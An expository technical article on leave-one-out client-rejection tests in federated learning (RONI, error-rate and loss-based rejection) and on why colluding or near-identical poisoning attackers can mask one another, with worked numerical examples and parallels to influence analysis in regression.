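# Leave-one-out client tests in federated learning and colluding attackers whose updates cancel

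## Federated training and the problem of hostile clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends a central server only an update, meaning a proposed change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into one new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the words people type and the photos they take are good training material but are often private and large in volume. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank all use federated learning.

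The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot easily tell an honestly trained update from one written to damage the model. One defense is a leave-one-out test. The server recomputes the combined model without each client in turn, measures the validation loss (the model's error on a small trusted dataset), and rejects the clients whose removal lowers this loss most. But hostile clients may coordinate their updates, with some pushing the model one way and some the other. The effect of removing one of them can then be a poor guide to the effect of removing several.

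### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model further on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each reduce the error on a handful of examples. The client then subtracts the model it received from the model it trained and returns the difference, called its update. The server applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the updates into one new model, and the next round starts from that model.

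The number of clients depends on the kind of deployment. Cross-device training, according to Khan and colleagues, involves a few thousand to billions of phones and similar devices, and the server picks a tiny fraction of them each round. Cross-silo training has at most about a hundred clients, typically banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ. A phone's data reflects one person's habits, so it does not represent the whole population. Such data are usually called "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of federated learning, along with the fact that some clients hold far more data than others. The data in a round can also depend on the time of day, because phones generally train while charging, and speakers of American and British English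 charge theirs at different times. So an update that looks odd next to the others may come from an honest client with unusual data.

### Four aggregation rules

The simplest rule is to take the unweighted mean of the updates. Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, also takes a mean but gives more weight to clients with more examples.

Averaging client updates gives no protection against a hostile client. Suppose nine honest clients each propose raising a parameter by 1, and a tenth wants the average to be 100. It sends 991, since (9 + 991)/10 = 100. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses, one hostile client that knows the other updates can make the weighted sum equal any vector. The client needs that knowledge to hit an exact target, but not to ruin the model.

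Researchers have proposed many replacements for the mean. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two that work on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts those values, drops a fixed fraction from each end, and averages the rest. In the example above, either rule returns 1, whatever the tenth client sends.

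Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of hostile clients that the server wants to withstand. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the smallest total. The proof that this works requires that n be larger than 2f + 2 and that honest updates not scatter too widely.

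None of these rules makes hostile clients harmless. Yin and colleagues show that, for a broad class of well-behaved problems, no method can push the error below the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm), where m is the number of machines, n is now the number of examples on each, and α is the hostile share. Adding machines shrinks only the second term. The rules can also perform worse in practice than such guarantees suggest. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) designed updates specifically to defeat Krum and raised its error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 0.11 to 0.75.

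The rules can also reduce accuracy when clients' data differ. *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software framework for testing robust aggregation, notes that these rules can mistake honest updates for outliers and discard them, so it offers a preliminary step that evens out the honest updates. The loss varies widely between rules. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared them on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. The mean and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%, but Krum, which keeps one client's update and discards the rest, reached only 46.9%.

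### What attackers want

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's behavior only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a classifier that errs on cars with stripes in the background. In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker adds a mark, such as a small letter "F", to a picture, and the model misclassifies any picture with that mark.

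The difference between untargeted attacks and backdoors matters for any defense that relies on validation loss. An untargeted attack can succeed only by raising the error on ordinary examples, so a good validation set will show the damage. A backdoor need not raise the error on an ordinary validation set, which contains no marked pictures. A leave-one-out test on such a set therefore provides little evidence of a backdoor, even when there is only one attacker.

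Untargeted attacks can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may have no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%. The company can use a validation set to compare candidate models, but not to measure how accurate its model would have been without the attack.

Attackers also differ in what they can alter. In data poisoning, they tamper with the training examples on a device and let the normal training software produce the update. In model poisoning, they write the update themselves. Only model poisoning lets them freely choose the update's size and direction, which gives them the precision they would need to make their updates cancel each other.

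### Clients that act together

Colluding attackers are hostile clients that choose their updates jointly. Theorists have generally allowed for them. Yin and colleagues assume that hostile machines can know the whole system and conspire. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) still describes coordinating clients as part of the standard setting, and also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are hostile. Any defense that uses the majority of clients to determine what is normal needs this assumption, because a hostile majority would make its own updates look normal.

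In a Sybil attack, one party registers and controls many fake identities, which may all run on the same device. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the usual form as many fake clients sending identical or slightly modified updates. Compromised genuine devices also usually send near-copies, according to *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), because in the standard attacks one hostile client works out a harmful update and shares it with the rest. Each copy then looks less unusual because others are close to it.

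But colluders can also divide the work. Blanchard and colleagues describe how this can defeat a naive precursor of Krum that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. For example, if eight honest clients send 1 and two hostile clients send 901 and 101, the average of all ten updates is (8 + 901 + 101)/10 = 101. The sum of squared distances is always smallest at the average, so the server selects the 101. Neither hostile client could have done this alone. Replacing the 901 with an honest 1 lowers the average to 11, and replacing the 101 instead lowers it to 91. In both cases an honest update is nearest the average, so the server selects it. Krum avoids this because it ignores distant updates. With f = 2, it counts only each update's six nearest neighbors, which gives the honest clients a score of 0 and the client at 101 a score of 60,000.

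### Whether collusion is practical

All of this assumes that an attacker can control enough clients, and researchers disagree about how hard that is. Mouri and colleagues argue that compromising enough devices is prohibitively difficult. Published attacks typically need about 20% of the clients, which means 200,000 phones in a system of a million. The attacker must break into these phones and then stay in contact with them through a command server. Firewalls may detect the server, and losing it would end the attack. Phones also join and leave unpredictably. Hospitals and banks are fewer but better guarded, and Mouri and colleagues do not consider collusion among them a realistic threat.

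Mouri and colleagues have a reason to emphasize this point, since they go on to propose an attack that needs no communication, but the argument is older than their paper. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so 200,000 of them would cost $5 million, not counting the cost of modifying and running them. They consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for the share of clients whose updates an attacker can rewrite. At that share, even the unprotected mean still worked in their experiments, though accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They call this highly robust, which seems generous for a ten-point loss on FEMNIST, but it is far from the total failure that the 991 example would suggest.

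Random sampling also makes collusion within a round harder. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and the server draws 50 at random, about one round in 200 contains any hostile client, and only about one in 80,000 contains two or more. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) mentions larger rounds, of 10,000 users out of 10 million. With the same share of hostile clients, roughly a quarter of those rounds would contain two or more, though each hostile client would supply only one of the 10,000 updates.

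Cao and Gong (2022) respond in *MPAF* that an attacker need not break into any devices, because free software can emulate many Android devices on a single computer, all under the attacker's full control. In their experiments on Purchase, a benchmark dataset, a 10% share of fake clients cut the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean by 32%. They also object to the reasoning about averages, because security concerns the worst case. One hostile client can do serious harm if the server picks it near the end of training, when few rounds remain to repair the damage.

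Fake clients also remove most of the coordination problem, since one program can write all the updates, but they still have to get past registration. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a serious operator checks that its clients are genuine, and say that an operator who cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) take a middle position, in which mass fakery will not work against Gboard or Siri but may well work against applications built on third-party code. They add an intermediate attacker who compromises a few real devices and uses the data on them to make the fake clients more effective.

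Large-scale collusion looks implausible for a well-run keyboard app with hundreds of millions of users, but quite plausible for a smaller system with open enrollment. The 20% attacker share that Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark, and use in their own tests, fits the smaller system.

### When the server cannot see single updates

An update can reveal private information. In a keyboard model, for instance, the parameters that changed may show which words a person typed. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let the server learn only the sum of the updates.

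In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 3 and 5, agree on 40, and work modulo 100, so that numbers wrap around after 99, they send 43 and 65. Each number alone looks random to the server, but their sum, 108, wraps around to 8, the correct total. In the full protocol, clients also hold encrypted fragments of one another's secrets, so the server can still recover the total when up to a third of them drop out. The protocol protects clients from a curious server. It does not protect the server from hostile clients, since its security analysis assumes that clients follow the protocol honestly.

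*CQSA* (2026) notes that hiding the individual updates limits the server's ability to detect hostile behavior. Hiding them also conflicts directly with a leave-one-out test, which needs the model without client k. A server that held both the sum of all updates and the sum without client k could subtract the second from the first and recover client k's update, which the protocol was supposed to hide.

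Median, trimmed mean and Krum are also difficult to use, because they have to compare updates and a sum does not allow that. Some newer protocols let the server learn the distances between updates without learning the updates themselves, which suits rules like Krum. *FORTA* (2025) describes this approach and warns that converting the updates into the whole numbers that the cryptography requires can reduce accuracy. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still calls it unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods, most of which were designed for sums.

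## How a leave-one-out test scores and rejects clients

A server that can read individual updates can test how each one affects the model. Researchers first developed this kind of test for spam filters, applying it to single training emails.

### Reject on Negative Impact

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who writes 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter unusable. SpamBayes learns from past mail which words suggest spam. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam, so it begins to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail to the spam folder.

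The Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defense tests each email before the spam filter learns from it. RONI draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool of mail. It trains one filter on the 20 messages alone and another on the 20 plus the new email, then counts how many more of the 50 the second filter gets wrong. It does this five times and discards the email if the average increase in errors is large. In preliminary tests, RONI discarded every dictionary email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognized correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated the two.

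RONI failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack. The attacker wants the filter to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, and fills the attack emails with words that message will probably contain. The validation sample does not include the future message, so it shows little of the damage, just as it shows little of the damage from a backdoor.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) wrote in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that nobody had yet applied RONI to federated learning, and they tried it on single client updates. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit, and five Sybils that labeled 1s as 7s. The server scored the updates on 10,000 validation images spread evenly over the digits. Over 3,000 rounds, every client except the honest one with the 1s scored below zero, which meant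 rejection. An honest client trained only on 4s pushes the model toward answering "4", which raises the error on the other nine digits, so it looks much like an attacker on this test.

### Rejection by error rate and by loss

Fang and colleagues turned the idea into a complete defense with two versions. In both, the server aggregates model A from all clients and model B from all clients but one, then compares the two models. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) uses the share of validation examples that each model misclassifies, and the difference E_A − E_B is the omitted client's error rate impact. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) uses each model's cross-entropy loss, which also reflects how much probability the model gave to the right answer, and the difference L_A − L_B is the client's loss impact. A positive value of either means the model is worse with the client than without it.

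One round of LFR goes as follows:

1. The server applies its aggregation rule to all n updates, which gives model A.
2. For each client in turn, it applies the same rule to the other n − 1 updates, which gives n versions of model B.
3. It measures the loss of A and of every B on the validation set, and subtracts to get each client's loss impact.
4. It ranks the clients by loss impact and rejects the c highest, where c is an upper bound on the number of hostile clients.
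5. It aggregates the remaining n − c updates into the new global model.

ERR differs only in step 3. Fang and colleagues also tried a combination, Union, in which the server rejects every client that either ERR or LFR would reject. Union removes between c and 2c clients. *FedGraM* (2025), a later paper on another defense, uses the older name RONI for ERR, the comparison of error rates with and without each client.

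The choice between error rate and loss matters most when there are many clients. With a validation set of 100 examples, the size that Fang and colleagues used, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point. Removing one client out of 100 will often change the model too little to alter any of its answers, so many clients tie with a score of zero. The loss still changes because it depends on the predicted probabilities, which shift even when the answers stay the same. This is probably one reason LFR did about as well as ERR or better in their experiments.

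RONI adds one suspect email to a baseline, which Fung and colleagues describe as trusted data. Federated versions such as LFR instead remove one client from the full set, so any other hostile clients remain in both models that the server compares.

Fang and colleagues credit RONI for the error rate version and TRIM for the loss version. TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues designed to defend against poisoned training data, searches for the model and the set of examples of a given size that together give the lowest loss. LFR also uses the loss, but instead of searching over sets, it tests clients one at a time and then rejects c of them together. None of the five steps checks whether the model from step 5 has a lower loss than model A.

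### What the server needs

LFR takes fairly little computation. To score n clients, the server does n + 1 aggregations and n + 1 evaluations, plus one more aggregation at the end. With 100 clients and 100 validation examples, it evaluates 101 models and makes 10,100 predictions per round. No client has to train again, whereas RONI trains new filters to test a single email.

The bound c is harder to supply. Fang and colleagues assume that the server knows it, as Krum and the trimmed mean require. *FedVal* (2023), which proposes another defense based on validation data, counts LFR among the stronger defenses but criticizes this requirement. Because LFR uses a quota, it rejects c clients even in a round without attackers, whereas RONI uses a cutoff and can accept everything. In the main setup of Fang and colleagues, 20 of 100 clients were hostile. With c = 20, Union could reject as many as 40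 clients, in which case at least 20 of them would be honest. Fang and colleagues also warn that their defenses slow learning, since clients with new kinds of data may look malicious.

The test also needs a validation set. Fang and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test examples, so it matched the data on which they judged the final model. A real operator has to find such data, and the survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that this is not always feasible. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make the stronger objection that building a realistic validation set requires the server to know how the clients' data are distributed, which conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. This seems right for a hospital network with very different patients at each site.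 It is less of a problem for a company that already has a good public or purchased dataset for the same task.

The aggregation rule also affects the scores. Krum keeps a single update, so removing a client it did not select can leave the model unchanged. Many clients can then have a loss impact of zero, and the server cannot use the ranking to choose which of them to reject. The mean gives every client some influence, which also makes it the easiest rule to analyze.

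### The score under mean aggregation

Let w be the model's parameters, w* the parameters with the lowest validation loss, and

L(w) = ½‖w − w*‖²,

which is half the squared distance between them. Real losses are more complicated, but a smooth loss often behaves roughly like this near its minimum, though it may be steeper in some directions than in others.

Let uᵢ be client i's update, ū the mean of all n updates, and dᵢ = uᵢ − ū the client's deviation from that mean. Let e = w − w* be the error of the model that the server gets from all n updates. Without client i, the mean of the updates is

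(nū − uᵢ)/(n − 1) = ū − dᵢ/(n − 1).

Removing the client therefore changes the error from e to e − dᵢ/(n − 1). The loss impact is the loss with the client minus the loss without it:

½‖e‖² − ½‖e − dᵢ/(n − 1)‖² = e·dᵢ/(n − 1) − ‖dᵢ‖²/(2(n − 1)²).

The dot product e·dᵢ in the first term multiplies the two vectors parameter by parameter and adds the products. It is positive when the client deviates from the mean in broadly the same direction as the model deviates from the best model. So a client gets a high score if it pulled the model further in the direction it was already wrong. All n clients, including attackers, contribute to the error e. If one of them changes its update, e and the mean both change, so the scores of clients whose updates stayed the same may change too.

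The second term is never positive, so it can only lower the loss impact. It accounts for overshoot, where removing a client moves the mean past the best value. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1, one client proposes 3.8, and nine others propose 0.8 on average. The client at 3.8 pulls the mean up to 1.1, which is slightly too high, but removing it would lower the mean to 0.8, which is further from 1. The first term is 0.1 × 2.7/9 = 0.03 and the second subtracts 0.045, so the loss impact is −0.015 and the test correctly treats the client as helpful, given what the others sent.

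Overshoot matters less as n grows, because the second term shrinks as 1/(n − 1)² and the first only as 1/(n − 1). For fixed e and dᵢ, both terms become small when there are many clients, so the server has to rank smaller differences.

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the first terms in the formula sum to zero over all clients. The loss impacts then add up to minus the sum of the second terms. This total cannot be positive, so if some clients appear harmful, others must appear helpful. A loss impact therefore compares an update with the rest of the round, and is weak evidence of the update's quality on its own.

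### A case with one attacker

Suppose ten clients train a single parameter that starts at 0 and whose best value is 1. Nine honest clients send +1 and one hostile client sends −6. The mean is (9 − 6)/10 = 0.3, so the error is −0.7 and the loss is ½ × 0.49 = 0.245.

Without the attacker, the mean is 1 and the loss is 0, so the attacker's loss impact is +0.245. Without one of the honest clients, the mean falls to (8 − 6)/9, or about 0.222, and the loss rises to about 0.302, so an honest client's loss impact is about −0.057. With c = 1, the server rejects the attacker and gets the best model.

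The formula gives the same result. The attacker deviates from the mean by −6.3, so the first term is (−0.7)(−6.3)/9 = 0.49 and the second subtracts 0.245. An honest client deviates by +0.7, which has the opposite sign to the error, so both of its terms are negative.

The result is the same for any wrong value the attacker sends, not just −6. The attacker's deviation is always nine times the error, and each honest client's deviation is minus the error. The attacker's loss impact therefore equals the whole loss, the highest value any client can have, and every honest client scores below zero. In practice, honest updates vary, and an attacker could hide among them by sending a value that is only slightly wrong. This does little harm in one round, but the harm could add up over many.

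The result depends on the validation set. Suppose the server's examples are so unrepresentative that the lowest validation loss is at 0 instead of 1. The same ten updates now give an error of +0.3. The server still calculates the loss impacts correctly, but because its target is wrong, the attacker's becomes −0.455 and an honest client's about +0.020, so the server rejects an honest client and keeps the attacker.

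### Paying clients by the same comparison

A server may also want to know how much each client contributes so that it can pay for good updates. The leave-one-out score reverses the sign of the same comparison by subtracting the loss with the client from the loss without it, so a positive score means the client appears helpful. In the example above, each honest client scores about +0.057 and the attacker scores −0.245. Fung and colleagues used the same sign convention for their RONI scores, so a score below zero meant rejection.

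Definitions of the score can also differ in how they remove a client. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) defines it as v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ), where M is the aggregated model, Uᵢ is client i's share of the combined update, and v measures performance. This subtracts the client's share without averaging the rest again. In the example, the attacker's share is −6/10 = −0.6, so removing it leaves the model at 0.9, not 1. If v is based on the loss, with the sign set so that helpful clients score positive, the attacker scores −0.240 and an honest client +0.075. Subtracting the share is equivalent to replacing the client's update with zero, while averaging again is equivalent to replacing it with the mean of the others. Both versions rank the clients the same way here, but their scores differ.

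Plain subtraction has an advantage under secure aggregation, where the server sees only the sum of the updates. Each client knows its own update and the new model, so it can compute M − Uᵢ itself and score the result if the server shares the test data. But as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out, a selfish client can lie about the score it reports. They propose a score that relies on the other clients' evaluations instead, and assume that clients do not collude.

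If the server pays clients according to their scores, a scoring error can lead it to pay an attacker for making the model worse, as well as leave the attacker in the training. Suppose the server divides 900 dollars among clients with positive scores, in proportion to those scores. In the example, each honest client gets 100 dollars and the attacker gets nothing. If a mistake gave the attacker the same score as an honest client, the attacker would get 90 dollars and each honest client would lose 10.

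*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows that clients can deliberately raise their contribution scores. The attacker has poor data, but it uses earlier global models to predict the next one and sends an update that matches the prediction. The attack raised scores under five evaluation methods, one of which uses each client's marginal effect on validation loss. The attacker wants a larger share of the budget and doesn't aim to damage the model, whose accuracy stayed intact. The paper gives the example of banks that share the profit from a joint model according to their contributions.

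This attack does not require clients whose updates offset one another. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, identify a more basic limitation of leave-one-out scores: they do not capture interactions between clients' contributions. This limitation also affects rejection whenever c is larger than 1, because the server then removes several clients together after testing each one only individually.

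## Why a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects

The effect of removing several clients together usually differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so testing clients one at a time and then rejecting them together can do harm. The formula for the mean shows why the effects don't add up.

### The loss impact of a group

Let S be a set of s clients, and let D be the sum of their deviations dᵢ from the mean of all n updates. Without these clients, the mean of the remaining updates is ū − D/(n − s), so the error changes from e to e − D/(n − s). The group impact is the loss with all of S in the model minus the loss with all of S left out:

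e·D/(n − s) − ‖D‖²/(2(n − s)²).

For s = 1, this is the loss impact of a single client. For larger groups, the divisor n − s is smaller than n − 1, because each removal leaves fewer clients to average over. The same deviation therefore moves the mean further. The squared length of D also contains something new:

‖D‖² = Σ‖dᵢ‖² + 2Σdᵢ·dⱼ,

where the last sum runs over every pair of clients in S. Single-client scores include the squares but never the products dᵢ·dⱼ, which are positive when two clients deviate in broadly the same direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions.

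The products matter more as the group grows because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of clients, and 20 clients form 190 pairs. Suppose 20 of 100 clients share the same deviation d. The squared terms in their 20 individual scores add up to about ‖d‖²/980. The squared term in the group formula is ‖d‖²/32, about 31 times as large.

A group of only two clients can have a loss impact opposite in sign to that of each member. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1, eight clients send 0.75, and two clients with unusual data send 3. The mean is 1.2 and the loss is 0.02. Removing either unusual client brings the mean to 1 and the loss to 0, so each has a loss impact of +0.02, the highest possible. Removing both brings the mean to 0.75 and raises the loss to 0.03125, so their group impact is −0.01125. With c = 2, LFR would reject both and make the model worse.

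In this example the product was positive, and the two removals together overshot the best value. When the product is negative, as it is for two opposed attackers, removing both may help by far more than the sum of their separate scores.

### Near-identical attackers under the mean

Under the mean, a leave-one-out test copes well with the usual attack, in which hostile clients send near-copies of one harmful update.

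Suppose seven honest clients send +1, three attackers send −6, and the best value is again 1. The mean is (7 − 18)/10 = −1.1, so the error is −2.1 and the loss is 2.205. Removing one attacker raises the mean to about −0.556 and lowers the loss to about 1.210, so each attacker has a loss impact of about +0.995. Removing one honest client lowers the mean to about −1.333 and raises the loss to about 2.722, so each honest client has an impact of about −0.517. With c = 3, LFR rejects the three attackers.

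The attackers' three separate loss impacts sum to about 2.99, but removing all three can reduce the loss by only 2.205, since that is all the loss there is. Removing them one after another moves the mean by 0.54, then 0.68, then 0.875, with the steps growing because fewer clients remain. The loss falls by 0.995, then 0.827, then 0.383. These reductions shrink because the loss depends on the squared distance from the best value, so moving the mean by a given amount reduces the loss less when the mean is closer to that value. The joint effect is therefore larger than the sum of the separate effects for the parameter, but smaller for the loss.

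Identical attackers score higher than honest clients even when the attackers are the majority, as long as the honest clients all send the best value. The attackers then deviate from the mean in the direction of the error, and the honest clients deviate the other way. With three honest clients and seven attackers, each attacker scores about +1.12 and each honest client about −2.82. The validation set gives the server a reference that doesn't depend on the majority, though the server would have to set c to 7 to remove all the attackers.

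ERR, the version based on error rates, is less reliable against copies. Suppose the model classifies the validation examples correctly only when the parameter is above 0.5. Removing one attacker brings the parameter to −0.556 and removing two brings it to 0.125, so the answers stay wrong. Removing an honest client doesn't change the answers either. All ten clients therefore have an error rate impact of zero, even though removing all three attackers would correct every answer. This effect is called masking, because each attacker hides the harm done by the other two.

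### Near-identical attackers under Krum

Krum can produce the same tie even when the server measures loss. In the attack that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum, the attacker chooses one harmful update that points away from the direction in which training would otherwise move the model. The other hostile clients send near-copies within a small distance ε of it, so the harmful update has several close neighbors and Krum is more likely to select it. To find how far the harmful update can go, the attacker starts with a large step and halves it until Krum selects the update. Fang and colleagues set ε to 0.01 instead of 0 because a server could easily spot exact duplicates.

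Krum can select an update sent by colluding attackers even when it is further from the honest updates than they are from one another. Suppose three of ten clients are hostile and the server sets f = 3. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its five nearest neighbors and selects the update with the lowest total. Suppose also that the squared distance between any two honest updates is 2, which is possible when the model has many parameters, and that the attackers all send the same update, at a squared distance of 2.5 from every honest one. An honest update's total is 5 × 2 = 10. The five nearest neighbors of an attacker's update are two identical copies at distance zero and three honest updates, so its total is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, and Krum selects it.

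If the server leaves out one attacker, Krum counts four neighbors. Each of the two remaining copies still has a total squared distance of 7.5 to its neighbors, against 8 for an honest update, so Krum selects another copy and the model doesn't change. Krum also selects a copy if the server leaves out an honest client, so all ten clients have a loss impact of exactly zero. But if the server left out two attackers at once, the remaining copy would have a total of 7.5 against 6 for an honest update, and Krum would select an honest update.

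This may explain why LFR reduced the error rate under the Krum attack only from 0.72 to 0.58 in the experiments of Fang and colleagues, compared with 0.14 without an attack. The explanation is inferred from the rule, because they report error rates for whole models and not the scores of single clients. With ε above zero, the copies would also differ slightly, so their scores would be close to zero rather than exactly tied.

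### Masking in regression

Statisticians knew about masking long before federated learning. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), Hampel discussed in 1974 how it complicates the search for several outliers. Masking can occur in linear regression, which fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) by minimizing the squared vertical distances to the data points. To find points with too much influence, analysts often delete each point in turn and refit the line.

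Peña and Yohai (1992), in *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, explain why deleting one point at a time can fail to reveal influential points. When several points affect the regression line in similar ways, deleting one changes the line little because the others still have the same effect. They distinguish masking, in which an outlier escapes detection because of other outliers, from swamping, in which hidden outliers make a good point look like an outlier.

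One of their examples uses measurements of a star cluster in which four giant stars do not fit the pattern of the rest. They measure influence with Cook's distance, which is based on the squared changes in all the fitted values after a deletion. The four giants have Cook's distances of 0.06, 0.14, 0.23 and 0.41 when deleted one at a time, and a joint distance of 41.44 when deleted together. Squaring explains some of this gap, because doubling a change quadruples the score. But if the four separate changes added up, all in the same direction, the joint distance would be about 3.

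Masking and swamping occur together in data on international phone calls from Belgium, where six of the 24 points are outliers. The largest Cook's distance, 0.27, belongs to an outlier, but the next two, 0.22 and 0.17, belong to good points. An analyst who knew there were six outliers and deleted the six highest-scoring points, as LFR does with c = 6, would remove three outliers and three good points. Four good points at the end of the series also look very influential as a group, with a joint Cook's distance of 6.93, but this falls to 0.80 once the six outliers are removed.

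Masking can also occur in tests that delete nothing and instead flag cases far from a fitted relationship. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates this with 200 simulated cases, 20 of them outliers. The outliers pull an ordinary fit toward themselves, which hides them and makes many clean cases look suspicious. A robust fit, which limits the pull of outliers, flags all 20 and almost none of the clean cases.

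In *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*, Roberts, Zheng and Martin describe a point as masked if it becomes influential only after one or more others are removed. This definition fits the Krum example, where removing an attacker affects the model only if another attacker is already gone.

### Exact scores can still select the wrong set

There are far too many possible groups to avoid these errors by testing every one. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at one microsecond per set. Sets of 11 would take about four and a half years. So analysts often score points individually and take the k highest-scoring ones.

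Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this shortcut can fail in ordinary linear regression when the goal is to find the k points whose removal most increases the model's prediction for a chosen test case. Many methods only estimate the effect of removing a point, and these estimates can misidentify even the single most influential one. The paper also shows that the selection can still be wrong when it uses the exact effect of each removal. This second result is the relevant one for LFR, which also calculates each client's effect exactly.

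The argument uses leverage (h), which measures how strongly a point's own outcome pulls the fitted value at that point. *Unusual and Influential Data* explains that in a straight-line fit, leverage is 1/n at the average horizontal position and grows with the squared horizontal distance from it. The formula for the effect of removing a point divides by 1 − h, so removing a high-leverage point has a larger effect than removing a low-leverage point with the same pull on the prediction.

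Now suppose the data contain c identical copies of a point. Removing one copy involves the divisor 1 − h, but removing all of them multiplies the numerator by c and changes the divisor to 1 − ch. The effect of removing all c copies, divided by the effect of removing one, is

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

This ratio is always larger than c when there are at least two copies, and it grows without bound as h approaches 1/c. With ten copies and h = 0.09, it is 10 × 0.91/0.10 = 91, so removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one. When only one is removed, the other nine keep the line almost where it was, but removing all ten leaves no copies to keep it there.

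Because of this super-additive effect, which Hu and colleagues call "amplification", ranking points by their single scores can lead to the wrong cluster. Suppose one cluster contains two identical points with leverage 0.4, and removing either one alone raises the prediction by 1. Another cluster contains two identical points with leverage 0.1, and removing either one alone raises it by 1.5. The ranking puts the second pair first, but removing both points in that pair raises the prediction by 2.25 × 1.5, or about 3.4, while removing both points in the first pair raises it by 6 × 1 = 6.

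Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about cancellation, in which removing a set has a smaller effect than removing only part of it. This can happen with as few as five data points. Suppose three points lie on the line y = 0, at x = −1, 0 and 1, and two stray points lie below it, at (−5, −1) and (2, −1). The line fitted to all five predicts about −0.46 at x = −1.5. Removing the left stray raises that prediction by about 0.81, and removing the right one raises it by about 0.16. No other single removal raises it, so ranking points by their individual effects selects both strays. But removing both raises the prediction by only about 0.46, less than removing the left stray alone. Once the left stray is gone, the right one tilts the line down on the right and up on the left, which lifts the prediction at x = −1.5 above 0. Removing the right stray as well brings the prediction back down to 0.

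The theorem covers a narrow class of cases in which all the outcomes except two lie exactly on the true line, and the test case is a particular weighted mix of those two points. The other points must be enough to determine the line on their own. The two stray points must also have non-zero cross-leverage, meaning that the outcome of one affects the fitted value at the other. Under these conditions, Hu and colleagues prove that the ranking selects the wrong set for some ratio between the two points' errors. The result also holds for a range of other test cases, but they acknowledge that it depends critically on the choice of test case. The theorem shows that exact single scores can fail, but gives no estimate of how often they do in real data.

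### What carries over from regression to clients

Group effects are also non-additive in federated learning, but the mechanism is partly different. Regression refits its coefficients after each deletion, so the remaining points can gain or lose influence over a given prediction by different amounts. When a server that aggregates by the mean removes s of n clients within a round, it averages the remaining updates again without changing them, and each one's weight rises from 1/n to 1/(n − s).

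The mean is the simplest regression, which fits a single constant to all the data. Every client has leverage 1/n, and the ratio for c identical clients becomes c(n − 1)/(n − c). For 20 attackers among 100 clients, the ratio is 24.75, so removing all of them moves the model about a quarter further than 20 times the effect of one removal. This is far below the factor of 91 in the regression example, because equal weights prevent a small group from having high leverage.

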